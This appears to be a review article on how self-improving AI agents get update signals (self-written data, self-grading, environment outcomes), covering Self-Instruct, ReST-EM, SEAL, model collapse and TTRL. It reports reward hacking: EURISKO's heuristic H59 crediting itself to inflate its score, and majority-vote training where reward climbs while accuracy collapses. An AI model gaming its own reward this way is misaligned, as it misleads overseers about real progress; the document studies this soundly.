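# Feedback signals for self-improving AI agents: self-generated data, self-evaluation and environment outcomes

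## What a self-improving agent changes, and what tells it to change

A self-improving AI agent is a system built around a language model. It uses its own experience to change the model, or the software around it, so that it does better on later tasks. An agent here is a program that can act as well as answer, by reading files, calling tools, running code, and using the results to continue its work. Most agents do not change through use. A coding agent fixing its thousandth bug is the same program that fixed the first, unless engineers have retrained the model or rewritten its instructions in between. A self-improving agent takes over part of the engineers' job, including the difficult task of finding out whether a change is an improvement.

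The Gödel machine, a theoretical design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Nobody has proofs of that kind for a large language model and the code around it, so working systems rely on weaker evidence: examples the agent wrote, scores it gave itself, or what happened when it acted. In each case, the information that determines the change is the update signal.

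### The model and the scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Σ is the scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness". It consists of the prompts, memory, tools, and the code that controls what runs when. The agent also holds short-lived state while it works, such as its plan for the current task. Ren and colleagues leave this state out of A because the agent normally discards it when the task ends.

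Self-improvement is then a step from one version to the next:

Aₜ₊₁ = IMPROVE(A₁:ₜ ; Sₜ)

Sₜ is the update signal, which the agent produces by running, and A₁:ₜ is the history of its versions, which lets the system undo a harmful change. An update can change the weights θ, the scaffold Σ, or both. Weight updates are slow and expensive, but what the model learns can carry over to many tasks. Scaffold edits are quick and readable by engineers, and they can usually be undone by restoring a file.

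Most systems change either the agent's scaffold or the model's weights, but not both. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites an agent's code and leaves the model alone, while TTRL trains the weights and has no scaffold to edit. SIA, a system from Hexo Labs, changes both. In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) tested it on LawBench, a benchmark where the task is to match Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. Scaffold edits alone raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, mostly by building and tuning a conventional text classifier. When that stalled, the system switched to training the weights and reached 70.1%.

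The term "self-improving" is used loosely. In SIA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs and writes the edits, but the weights that change belong to a different model, gpt-oss-120b. This counts as self-improvement only if the agent is defined to include both models. Even when there is a single model, an ordinary training program usually updates θ, and the agent supplies the signal.

### Correcting an answer leaves the agent as it was

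Much of what people loosely call self-improvement lasts only for one task. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two common forms in their survey of how agents use feedback. In reflection, a model drafts an answer, criticises it, and revises it using the criticism. In retrying, the model produces complete solutions until one passes a check such as a unit test (a small piece of code that runs a program on a known input and compares the output with the expected result). Both can considerably raise the share of correct answers, but neither changes θ or Σ, so the next task starts from the same agent.

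*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for counting a system as self-evolving. The update must depend on the agent's own experience, its effect on behaviour must persist, and the system must start at least some of the learning itself. The first condition rules out standard distillation, where a student model learns from another model's outputs regardless of the student's own mistakes. The survey applies these conditions leniently because full autonomy is still a goal, and most existing systems achieve it only partly.

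Agents that use memory can be hard to classify. Reflexion, a system from 2023, has an agent write a note on why it failed and read that note before trying again. Liu and colleagues class this as correction at the time of answering, while Ren and colleagues discuss it as a way of improving the scaffold. Which is right depends on how long the agent keeps the note. The agent has changed only if it keeps the note for later tasks, because the note then alters m, the memory part of Σ.

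### How training uses a signal

Updating a scaffold mostly means editing text or code. Updating weights requires one of a few standard procedures, which differ in how much information they need.

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of a question and a target answer, and it adjusts the model's weights to make the target more probable. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the new weights θ minimise L(θ; D) + λΩ(θ, θ₀). L is the loss, typically a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the answers in the dataset D. Ω is an optional penalty for moving away from a starting point θ₀, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Because the procedure imitates all the answers in D, wrong answers become more probable along with the right ones.

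Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called the reward. The model makes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation, that compares attempts with one another. Suppose a model writes eight patches for the same bug, and each patch earns 1 if it works and 0 if not. If two work, the average is 0.25. The working patches score 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below, so training adjusts the weights to make the working patches more likely and the others less likely. If all eight work, or none do, every patch scores the same and the comparison provides no training signal.

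Preference training requires even less, only a judgement that one answer is better than another. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then use its scores for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation skips training a reward model and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Held-out evaluation measures whether an update helped by using tasks that played no part in making or choosing it. The term can easily be applied too loosely. LawBench has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, and Hebbar and colleagues describe their results as coming from the held-out test split. But in the weight-training phase, each attempt was a program that the system ran on the test split, and the outcome served as the reward. The 70.1% therefore shows how far the loop can raise a score that it uses as feedback. Accuracy on cases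 the system had never trained against could well be lower.

### Data, evaluation, trajectory

Ren and colleagues sort the signals for updating a model into three kinds.

Self-generated data, D, consists of training examples the agent writes. The agent samples questions and answers from its own model, and a filter may discard or down-weight the poor ones. The remaining examples are added to any existing data, and the natural next step is supervised fine-tuning.

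Self-evaluation, e, consists of judgements on the agent's outputs. The agent produces a set of several candidates, Y, for a task x, and an evaluator φ applies criteria κ to produce the signal e = φ(x, Y; κ). This signal can be a score, a preference between two candidates, a measure of how much the candidates agree, or a written critique. The evaluator can be the model that wrote the candidates, a second language model acting as a judge, or a trained reward model.

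The third kind is the trajectory, τ, a record of what the agent did and what followed. For a language-model agent, the record includes web pages, compiler errors and test results as well as numbers. Since the model can read all of it, the same record can supply rewards, examples to imitate, or pairs of good and bad attempts.

The survey sorts scaffold updates by which component changes, but the methods use much the same raw material: critiques, traces of past runs, successes and failures. They also follow the same loop, in which the agent collects a signal, filters or weights it, applies the update, and then keeps the new version or rolls back to an earlier one. The last step gets the least attention. In the survey's pseudocode, the update takes effect and the next round begins. Only the surrounding text mentions rollback, which it says a stored history makes possible. A system that uses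 rollback needs an acceptance rule, a test the new version must pass before it replaces the old one.

Real systems mix these signals, often within one round, and Ren and colleagues classify each method by its dominant signal. This is reasonable for a survey, but it makes a method's label a poor guide to how much to trust its signal.

### One bug, three ways to learn from it

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that a calendar function gives wrong weekdays in early 1900. The function wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The agent could learn from this in three ways. It could write fifty practice problems about faulty date functions, with solutions, and fine-tune on them. It could write several patches for the real bug, grade them itself, and train towards the one it graded highest. Or it could apply a patch, run the project's existing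 tests, and train on the outcome.

| Signal | Who chose the task? | Who proposed the answer? | Who decided it was good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems (D) | The agent | The agent | The agent, unless something else filters the data |
| Grading its own patch (e) | The user | The agent | The agent |
| Running the tests (τ) | The user | The agent | The tests, which the project's developers wrote |

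If the model has wrongly learned that every fourth year is a leap year, all fifty practice repairs may contain the mistake, and fine-tuning on them will entrench it. The model will also misgrade the real patches, because it judges them by the same wrong rule it used to write them. A test that checks that 1 March 1900 comes straight after 28 February will reject a patch with this mistake, whatever the model believes. Feedback is therefore external when something other than the agent's opinion determines whether the answer was good, and it matters much less who picked the task.

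Ren and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss Absolute Zero, a system that invents its own problems and runs code to check its solutions. They count its signal as coming from the environment even though the agent set the tasks. Some of their other examples are not classified by the source of the verdict. They list a method by Singh and colleagues under self-generated data, although it keeps only the model's solutions that pass an outside check such as unit tests. They list WebRL under environment experience because its agent navigates real web pages, although a trained reward model labels each attempt a success or a failure. Tests can also depend on a model's judgment. If the calendar agent writes its own tests, it does run them, but the expected answers come from the model that had the rule wrong.

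External feedback can still be wrong. The ground truth here is whether the function gives the right dates. A test suite is a proxy for that, and one with no dates from 1900 would pass the bad patch. A judge's approval is also a proxy, and an agent can learn to win it without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking.

### EURISKO and its user

These questions arose well before language models. In 1976 Douglas Lenat conceived a program to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how it worked. The program stored each heuristic as a data object with its own properties, including a number for its worth, so heuristics could edit other heuristics much as a present-day agent edits its prompts and tools. EURISKO had no trained model, so in the terms used above it consisted entirely of scaffold.

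EURISKO's best-known success came in a wargame tournament in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships, under several volumes of rules. It designed fleets and fought them against each other in simulation. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser, proposed design rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested them against records of earlier battles or in new ones. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO entered 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small missiles, and won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the game's rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

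EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, deleted heuristics that looked invalid or undesirable, and raised the worth of those that looked good. He gives himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%, and holds that neither could have won alone. Ren and colleagues, following a criticism Schmidhuber made in 1987, conclude that EURISKO depended heavily on its user for evaluation.

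Lenat's program used simulated battles, run overnight and unattended, to decide which fleets were better. The simulations followed the actual tournament's rules, so a loophole that won in simulation would win there too. Lenat judged the heuristics drawn from those battles. By his account, the program would have corrected some of the flawed ones itself, but only after wasting a great deal of time. It had less feedback in elementary mathematics, where there was no opponent to beat. There it found about 200 concepts that it rated interesting and that people later agreed were interesting, but no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already found what there was to find. He also concluded that automated discovery needs a domain where the program can simulate experiments or carry them out directly, and that access to a human expert is never quite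 as good.

EURISKO's heuristics could inflate their own internal scores. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why until they watched it run. Whenever the program made a new conjecture that it rated highly, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and received a share of the credit. Preventing this was hard because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards written there. The researchers eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

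## Training on data the agent writes for itself

A language model can write practice problems and solutions far faster than people can, and standard fine-tuning is enough to train on them. But fine-tuning also reinforces wrong answers, so the system needs a way to choose which examples to keep, and the main methods differ in how they choose.

### From seed tasks to a training set

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a pipeline that several later projects adopted. It started with the original GPT-3, which could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. When given a task, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point.

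The researchers wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. To generate more, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from people and two from its own earlier output, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, the researchers had it pick the label first and then write an input to fit, because when it wrote the input first, the examples leaned towards one label. For instance, when the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences that had none.

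A filter then rejected any instruction worded too much like an existing one, and any that mentioned images or graphs, which the model could not process. It also removed duplicates, inputs that appeared with two different outputs, and outputs that repeated the input. None of these rules tested whether an answer was right. When one of the researchers checked 200 random examples that had passed the filter, 58% had an acceptable output and 54% were valid in every part.

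Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the resulting 82,439 examples still raised its score for word overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unseen tasks. An early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human annotations, scored 40.8. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the benchmark's own human-made training set gave a score of 49.5, and adding the generated data raised it to 51.6.

The dataset helped despite its many errors because GPT-3 mostly lacked the form of a response, which a wrong answer can teach about as well as a right one. GPT-3 wrote the data with worked examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model learned to respond in the same way without them. Correctness did matter once the model had learned the form. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, the model trained on them did 10% better in human ratings.

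### What a filter adds

For tasks where the model already knows the format, the filter has to do more. Suppose a model with weights θ writes solution c to problem x with probability p(c | x), and a filter accepts that solution with probability r(x, c). Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write the distribution of accepted solutions as

q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

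where Z(x) is the share of all solutions to x that the filter accepts. Fine-tuning moves the model towards q. If r is the same for every solution the model is likely to write, it cancels against Z and q equals p, so the model trains on exactly what it would have written anyway. Song and colleagues prove this for a model that reviews its own code and approves all of it equally. Any information about which solutions are better has to enter through r.

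The share of correct answers in the kept data depends on how many wrong answers the filter passes. Suppose 30 of every 100 answers are correct and the filter passes 90% of them, or 27. If it also passes 20% of the 70 wrong answers, or 14, then 27 of the 41 kept answers are correct, about 66%. With a second filter that passes the same 27 correct answers but 60% of the wrong ones, or 42, only 27 of the 69 kept answers are correct, about 39%. The second filter keeps more data and just as many correct answers, so an engineer who looked only at the yield might prefer it.

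Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the filter's pass rate for correct answers divided by its pass rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 4.5 for the first filter and 1.5 for the second. The starting odds matter too, because if only 5% of the answers are correct before filtering, even the first filter produces data that are about 19% correct.

One reason a filter might pass 60% of wrong answers instead of 20% is that the answers are wrong in the same way. A filter that keeps the answer most samples agree on will remove scattered arithmetic errors. But a model that makes the leap-year mistake from the calendar example will repeatedly give the same wrong date, and the filter will count those answers as agreement.

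### Agreement among samples

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tested an agreement filter on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They had the model write 32 step-by-step solutions to each training question. They used the most common final answer as a pseudo-label, an unchecked answer treated as correct in training, and kept every solution that reached it. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 entrées and tips 20% of the total. Two solutions reach $108. A third leaves out the appetiser and gets $96, so the filter discards it.

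After fine-tuning, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single answer per question. Before fine-tuning, majority voting over 32 answers gave 74.4%, so much of the gain came from reaching with one answer nearly the accuracy that had required 32. Accuracy with voting also rose, to 82.1%, which means the model did more than learn to reproduce its old majority answers. Training on questions from six datasets also raised accuracy on tasks outside them.

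The filter worked because PaLM's larger majorities were more often right on the GSM8K training questions. Huang and colleagues then tried the method on UL2, a smaller public model, and single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 5.4% to 6.1%. They attribute the small gain to the model's size. Bad pseudo-labels may be a more specific reason. Before training, UL2's majority answer was right on only 6.4% of the test problems, so nearly all its pseudo-labels were probably wrong.

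The researchers also had PaLM write new questions from ten real ones, and kept those on which its answers strongly agreed. Training on these questions brought single-answer accuracy to 66.2%, about 7 points lower than training on the real ones. A possible drawback of the method is that it makes the model's answers less varied. The researchers suspect this because voting worked best with more randomness in the sampling after training than before.

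Later methods still use majority voting but apply the result differently in training. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes one that trains the model to prefer the most common answer over the least common, and another, TTRL, that rewards answers for agreeing with the majority. The same paper points out that counting votes requires answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which rules out essays and most open-ended work. Voting also assumes that the majority is usually right, but *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurts small models on most hard science problems.

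### Checked answers and unit tests

If somebody already knows the answers, the filter need not rely on the model's opinion at all. In ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Beyond Human Data*, a model writes many solutions to each problem, and the system keeps those that reach the known answer or pass the unit tests. It then fine-tunes on them and starts another round. Training maximises

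J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x) ]

where r is 1 for a solution that passes the check and 0 otherwise. Failed solutions therefore drop out entirely.

The researchers ran it on Google's PaLM 2 models, with 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 attempts at each of 2,342 introductory coding problems from APPS. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. The largest model's test accuracy rose by 6.34 points on MATH and 6.4 points on APPS, slightly more than that of smaller models.

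With one solution for each of about 5,000 MATH problems, fine-tuning the model on its own solutions worked better than fine-tuning it on human-written ones. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would normally write.

Repeating the loop helped only up to a point. On MATH, accuracy reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so improving the model between rounds helped. On APPS, the second round made test results worse, although performance on the training problems kept rising. The checks were still as accurate as before, but the model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems, which no filter on individual solutions can prevent.

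To limit this kind of drift, each round of ReST-EM fine-tunes the original model instead of the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues found that the two approaches did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on HumanEval, a coding benchmark the model had not been trained for.

A check on the final answer also misses solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. In early trials, these became much more common when the researchers gave the model the correct answer and had it write a justification. A problem the model never solves adds no training data, and the model found no correct solution to about a third of the MATH training problems. People also had to supply the problems and the answers or tests.

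### Judging data by what it teaches

The filters described so far select examples by their content. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead train a model on the data and measure whether it improves. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of statements that follow from the passage. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for the self-edit. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

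The researchers first tried standard reinforcement learning for the outer loop, including the group-relative method described earlier, but found it unstable and switched to ReST-EM. For each passage, they sampled five self-edits, tested each by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model, and trained on the one that helped most.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The second column below shows accuracy when the model learned one passage at a time, and the third when it learned 200 together.

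| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Restating the passage in several ways accounted for 6.2 points of the headline gain from 33.5% to 47.0%, and learning which restatements help accounted for the other 7.3. With 200 passages, reward training added only 2.8 points over the model's untrained attempts. Zweiger and colleagues had trained the model on single passages, so even this smaller gain shows that its skill carried over to a somewhat different setting.

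In a second experiment, the model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. It could rotate or flip the example grids to create more data, and set the learning rate and the number of training passes. Success rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the evaluation had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so the increase was from 8 to 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also selected puzzles that this small, one-billion-parameter model could solve under the best settings.

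The reward here is external, because the questions and their answers come from the dataset. It is also slow to compute. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take four to six hours if run one after another. The method also needs a set of questions for every passage, which ordinary text does not have. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context. Prepared questions would then be unnecessary, but if the model had misread the passage, the reward would favor self-edits that repeat the mistake.

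SEAL has trouble retaining what it learns. When the researchers updated one model on a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. The reward covered only the current passage, so nothing in the training discouraged forgetting.

### When each generation trains on the last

A dataset can lose variety even if every example in it passes inspection. Repeated training on model-written data can make a model less diverse and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. This can happen even in models that don't involve language and make no mistakes in the ordinary sense.

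Take 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and use them to estimate its mean and variance. Draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, discard the old ones, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. It comes out slightly low, because the sample mean always lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. On average each round keeps 99% of the variance:

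E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/100) σ²ₜ

After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. Extreme values disappear first, because a sample of 100 may contain none, and the next curve then makes them even rarer.

Something similar happens to language models, although their output can be unusual in many more ways than a sample from a bell curve. Song and colleagues credit Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with starting the systematic study of collapse, in experiments on simple statistical models, image models and the language model OPT. Song and colleagues summarize the process as errors building up and the model drifting from the true distribution, followed by the permanent loss of rare events. They conclude that fresh human data must enter the loop from time to time.

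*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) finds that collapse does not occur if each generation's output is added to the real data instead of replacing it. This is compatible with the earlier finding of collapse, which assumed that new output replaces the old data.

In the bell curve example, the data keeps most of its expected variance if the 100 original numbers stay in the pool and each generation adds 100 more. The t-th estimate uses 100t numbers and multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²). These losses shrink so fast that their combined effect stays small however long the process runs. After 100 generations, the expected variance is still about 98% of its starting value, although the original numbers make up only 1% of the pool.

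An agent's designers can usually accumulate data, since they control the training set and can keep the old examples. But the dataset then grows every round, and keeping old examples doesn't make the new ones correct. If the filter accepts mostly wrong answers, they will build up in the dataset, and the real data will be a shrinking share of what the model learns from.

### Code models that review their own code

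Song and colleagues studied the replacement case in four small code models. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs from a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. Two filters used fixed rules. One kept programs that Python could compile, and the other rejected short or repetitive ones. Two more used scores from the model itself. One kept the quarter of programs to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, and the other kept the quarter it most strongly labelled "good" over "bad".

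The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks with unit tests. The last three columns give results after five rounds.

| Model | Before training | No filter | Best fixed rule | Best self-filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
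| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended well below where it began. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs external verification, but their results do not really test that, because no filter in the study checks whether a program does its task. The compile filter mostly catches syntax errors. After one round of SantaCoder's compile-filtered run, only 12% of 500 programs ran cleanly, and 76% stopped because they could not import a library.

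The self-filter did best on HumanEval+ for three of the four models, but the margins are small. SantaCoder's 2.5-point advantage is about four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and the comparison uses single training runs. On MBPP+, another set of Python tasks, StarCoder2 did best with no filter.

The paper also describes a "rubber-stamp" regime, in which the "good or bad" filter scores the programs ever more highly while they get worse. The share that filter accepts cannot reveal this, because it keeps the top quarter whatever the scores are. The mechanism is plausible all the same, and the paper's theory gives some idea of when self-review would be safe. Let ε be the largest gap between the model's acceptance probabilities and those of a trusted reviewer, and let z₀ be the smallest share of the model's programs that the trusted reviewer would accept on any problem. The total difference between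 the two resulting distributions is then at most

2ε / (z₀ − ε)

With ε = 0.05 and z₀ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.22. If the model deteriorates until z₀ is 0.1, the bound rises to 2, the largest possible difference, and so guarantees nothing. A reviewer that was good enough for a competent model may therefore be useless for a worse one, even if the reviewer's errors have not grown.

Collapse across generations may not explain most of the decline. With no filter, SantaCoder lost 9.8 points in total, 7.9 of them in the first round, and StarCoder2 lost 17.0, 10.9 of them in the first round. Small losses of variety had little time to compound by then, so the fine-tuning recipe itself may have caused much of the decline. Training the same models on human-written code with the same recipe would help to separate the two causes.

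Adding fresh data did not prevent the decline either. In a further test, Song and colleagues filtered programs by execution and replaced 5% of each round's training set with new verified examples. The model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% without the new examples and 36% with no filter. This does not contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since the training loop still discarded its older data each round. But it suggests that adding a small amount of good data is no substitute for keeping the original set.

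ReST-EM also improved models by training them on their own code, at least in the first round. It filtered the code with unit tests, while Song and colleagues used weaker filters. But it also restarted from the original model each round, ran fewer rounds, and used much more capable models, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the tests.

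## Rewarding agreement and confidence

Huang and colleagues held one vote per question among PaLM's answers before training began, then fine-tuned PaLM on the winning answers. A reinforcement learning system can instead hold a new vote at every training step, using the model's latest answers. The winning answers serve as labels, so nobody has to supply any. These labels can get better or worse as the model does, because they come from its own answers.

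### Turning votes and confidence into rewards

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. As *TTRL* (2025) describes, the model writes several responses y₁, …, y_N to a question x, and the vote supplies a pseudo-label. Each response then earns

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) = maj(y₁, …, y_N), and 0 otherwise

where ans(y) is the final answer in y and maj is the most common answer in the group. The reference answers stay hidden during training, but the resulting score still belongs to a model adapted to those particular questions.

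The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often the model's individual responses are right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with two possible answers, the majority in a very large sample is correct if each response has a better than even chance of being correct, and wrong if the chance is worse than even. If each response is right 60% of the time, extra votes help: the majority of 9 votes is right about 73% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 95%. If each is right only 40% of the time, extra votes make the result worse, and those figures fall to 27% and 5%. With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more common than each of the others.

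Other methods skip the vote and reward confidence. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a system can score a response by how probable the model found the tokens it wrote:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here π is the model's probability distribution, or policy, and |y| is the number of tokens. This reward is called trajectory-level entropy. Sequence probability is similar, but it multiplies the token probabilities together and does not correct for length. Token-level entropy uses the whole distribution at each step, and the reward is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. Self-certainty measures how far that distribution is from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Unlike voting, these rewards don't require final answers that match exactly.

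### Why agreement sharpens a model

Counting votes adds no facts about the question, so it is not obvious why it should improve anything. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all these rewards do the same thing: they sharpen the model, making its likely responses more likely still. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where training normally checks answers against known ones.)

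Their derivation starts from a standard training objective:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Now define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy.

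With a majority-vote reward, the factor e^(r/β) is e^(1/β) for responses that agree with the majority and 1 for all others. If p is the share of responses that give the majority answer, its value at the optimum satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is right.

Suppose β = 1, so each update multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72, and the updated model becomes the reference for the next round. On each of two questions, the majority answer starts with 40% of the responses. It is right on one question and wrong on the other, where the correct answer has 30% of the responses.

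| Full updates | Responses giving the majority answer | Accuracy, majority right | Accuracy, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 93% | 3% |

The reward rises identically on both questions. Average accuracy also rises, from 35% to 48%, so an engineer watching the average would see steady progress while the model became less likely to answer the second question correctly.

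He and colleagues prove that the share of majority responses in this process converges geometrically to 1 if the initial majority answer stays the majority throughout and every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. The model ends up giving only those of its original responses that reached the majority answer, in their original relative proportions. If every update reached the optimum, each would eventually multiply the share of other answers by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β = 1.

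Real gradient steps are much smaller. When the researchers trained on a single problem with 1,024 responses per step, the leading answer's share grew from 12.7% to 39.4% over the first ten steps and reached 99.8% by the fiftieth. Their main experiments also leave out the KL penalty, so β has no direct counterpart there. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps, probably because 1/β is then 200 and, under the formula, a single full update would make almost any majority unanimous.

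### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They rewarded one version for correct answers and another for agreeing with the majority answer. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version at first matched or beat the version rewarded for correct answers. Its reward then kept rising while its accuracy fell, an example of reward hacking.

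The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch settings, KL penalty and number of responses for each of five rewards, and nearly every setting ended in decline. Drawing more responses per question ought to make the vote more reliable, but it made runs collapse sooner. Runs with 32 responses collapsed within 180 steps and those with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

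The end state is policy collapse, in which the model concentrates on one response regardless of whether it is correct. Under majority voting, a model that answers 0 to every question is always rewarded, because its answers all agree. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) gives an example from a model trained this way. Asked for m + n, where m/n is the value of a nested fraction in lowest terms, the model correctly finds m = 109 and n = 33, adds them to get 142, and then gives 0 as its final answer.

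To find out where the early gains come from, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

Training on many problems at once can do more damage. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL runs with three models. They found that the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, learned 0.7%, and got worse at 21.6%. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because a problem counts as learned only if the model goes from failure to success, but it can count as degraded even if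 the model can still sometimes solve it. Average accuracy can hide these losses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8% of the same problems.

The correct answer initially won about 58% of the votes held during training on problems that Llama eventually lost or never solved. By the last third of training, it won almost none. The convergence theorem cannot explain this because it assumes that the first majority keeps its lead. Some of the early wins may have been narrow and due to chance, but something outside the individual problem could also have pushed the vote toward a wrong answer.

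### Five rewards, several ways to fail

Although the five rewards all sharpen the model, He and colleagues found that they fail differently.

Sequence probability favours short responses. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 each come to less than 0.01. The model is more confident in each token of the longer response, but that response receives a much lower reward, so the model learns to cut its reasoning short. Both entropy rewards avoid this problem by averaging over the tokens, but a model can raise its average confidence by padding a response with repeated text, because once it has repeated a phrase a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict.

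Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly in these experiments. Voting depends only on the final answer, so it does not reward such token-level tricks. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is gentler because it pushes the model away from a uniform distribution without directly raising the probability of the text the model wrote.

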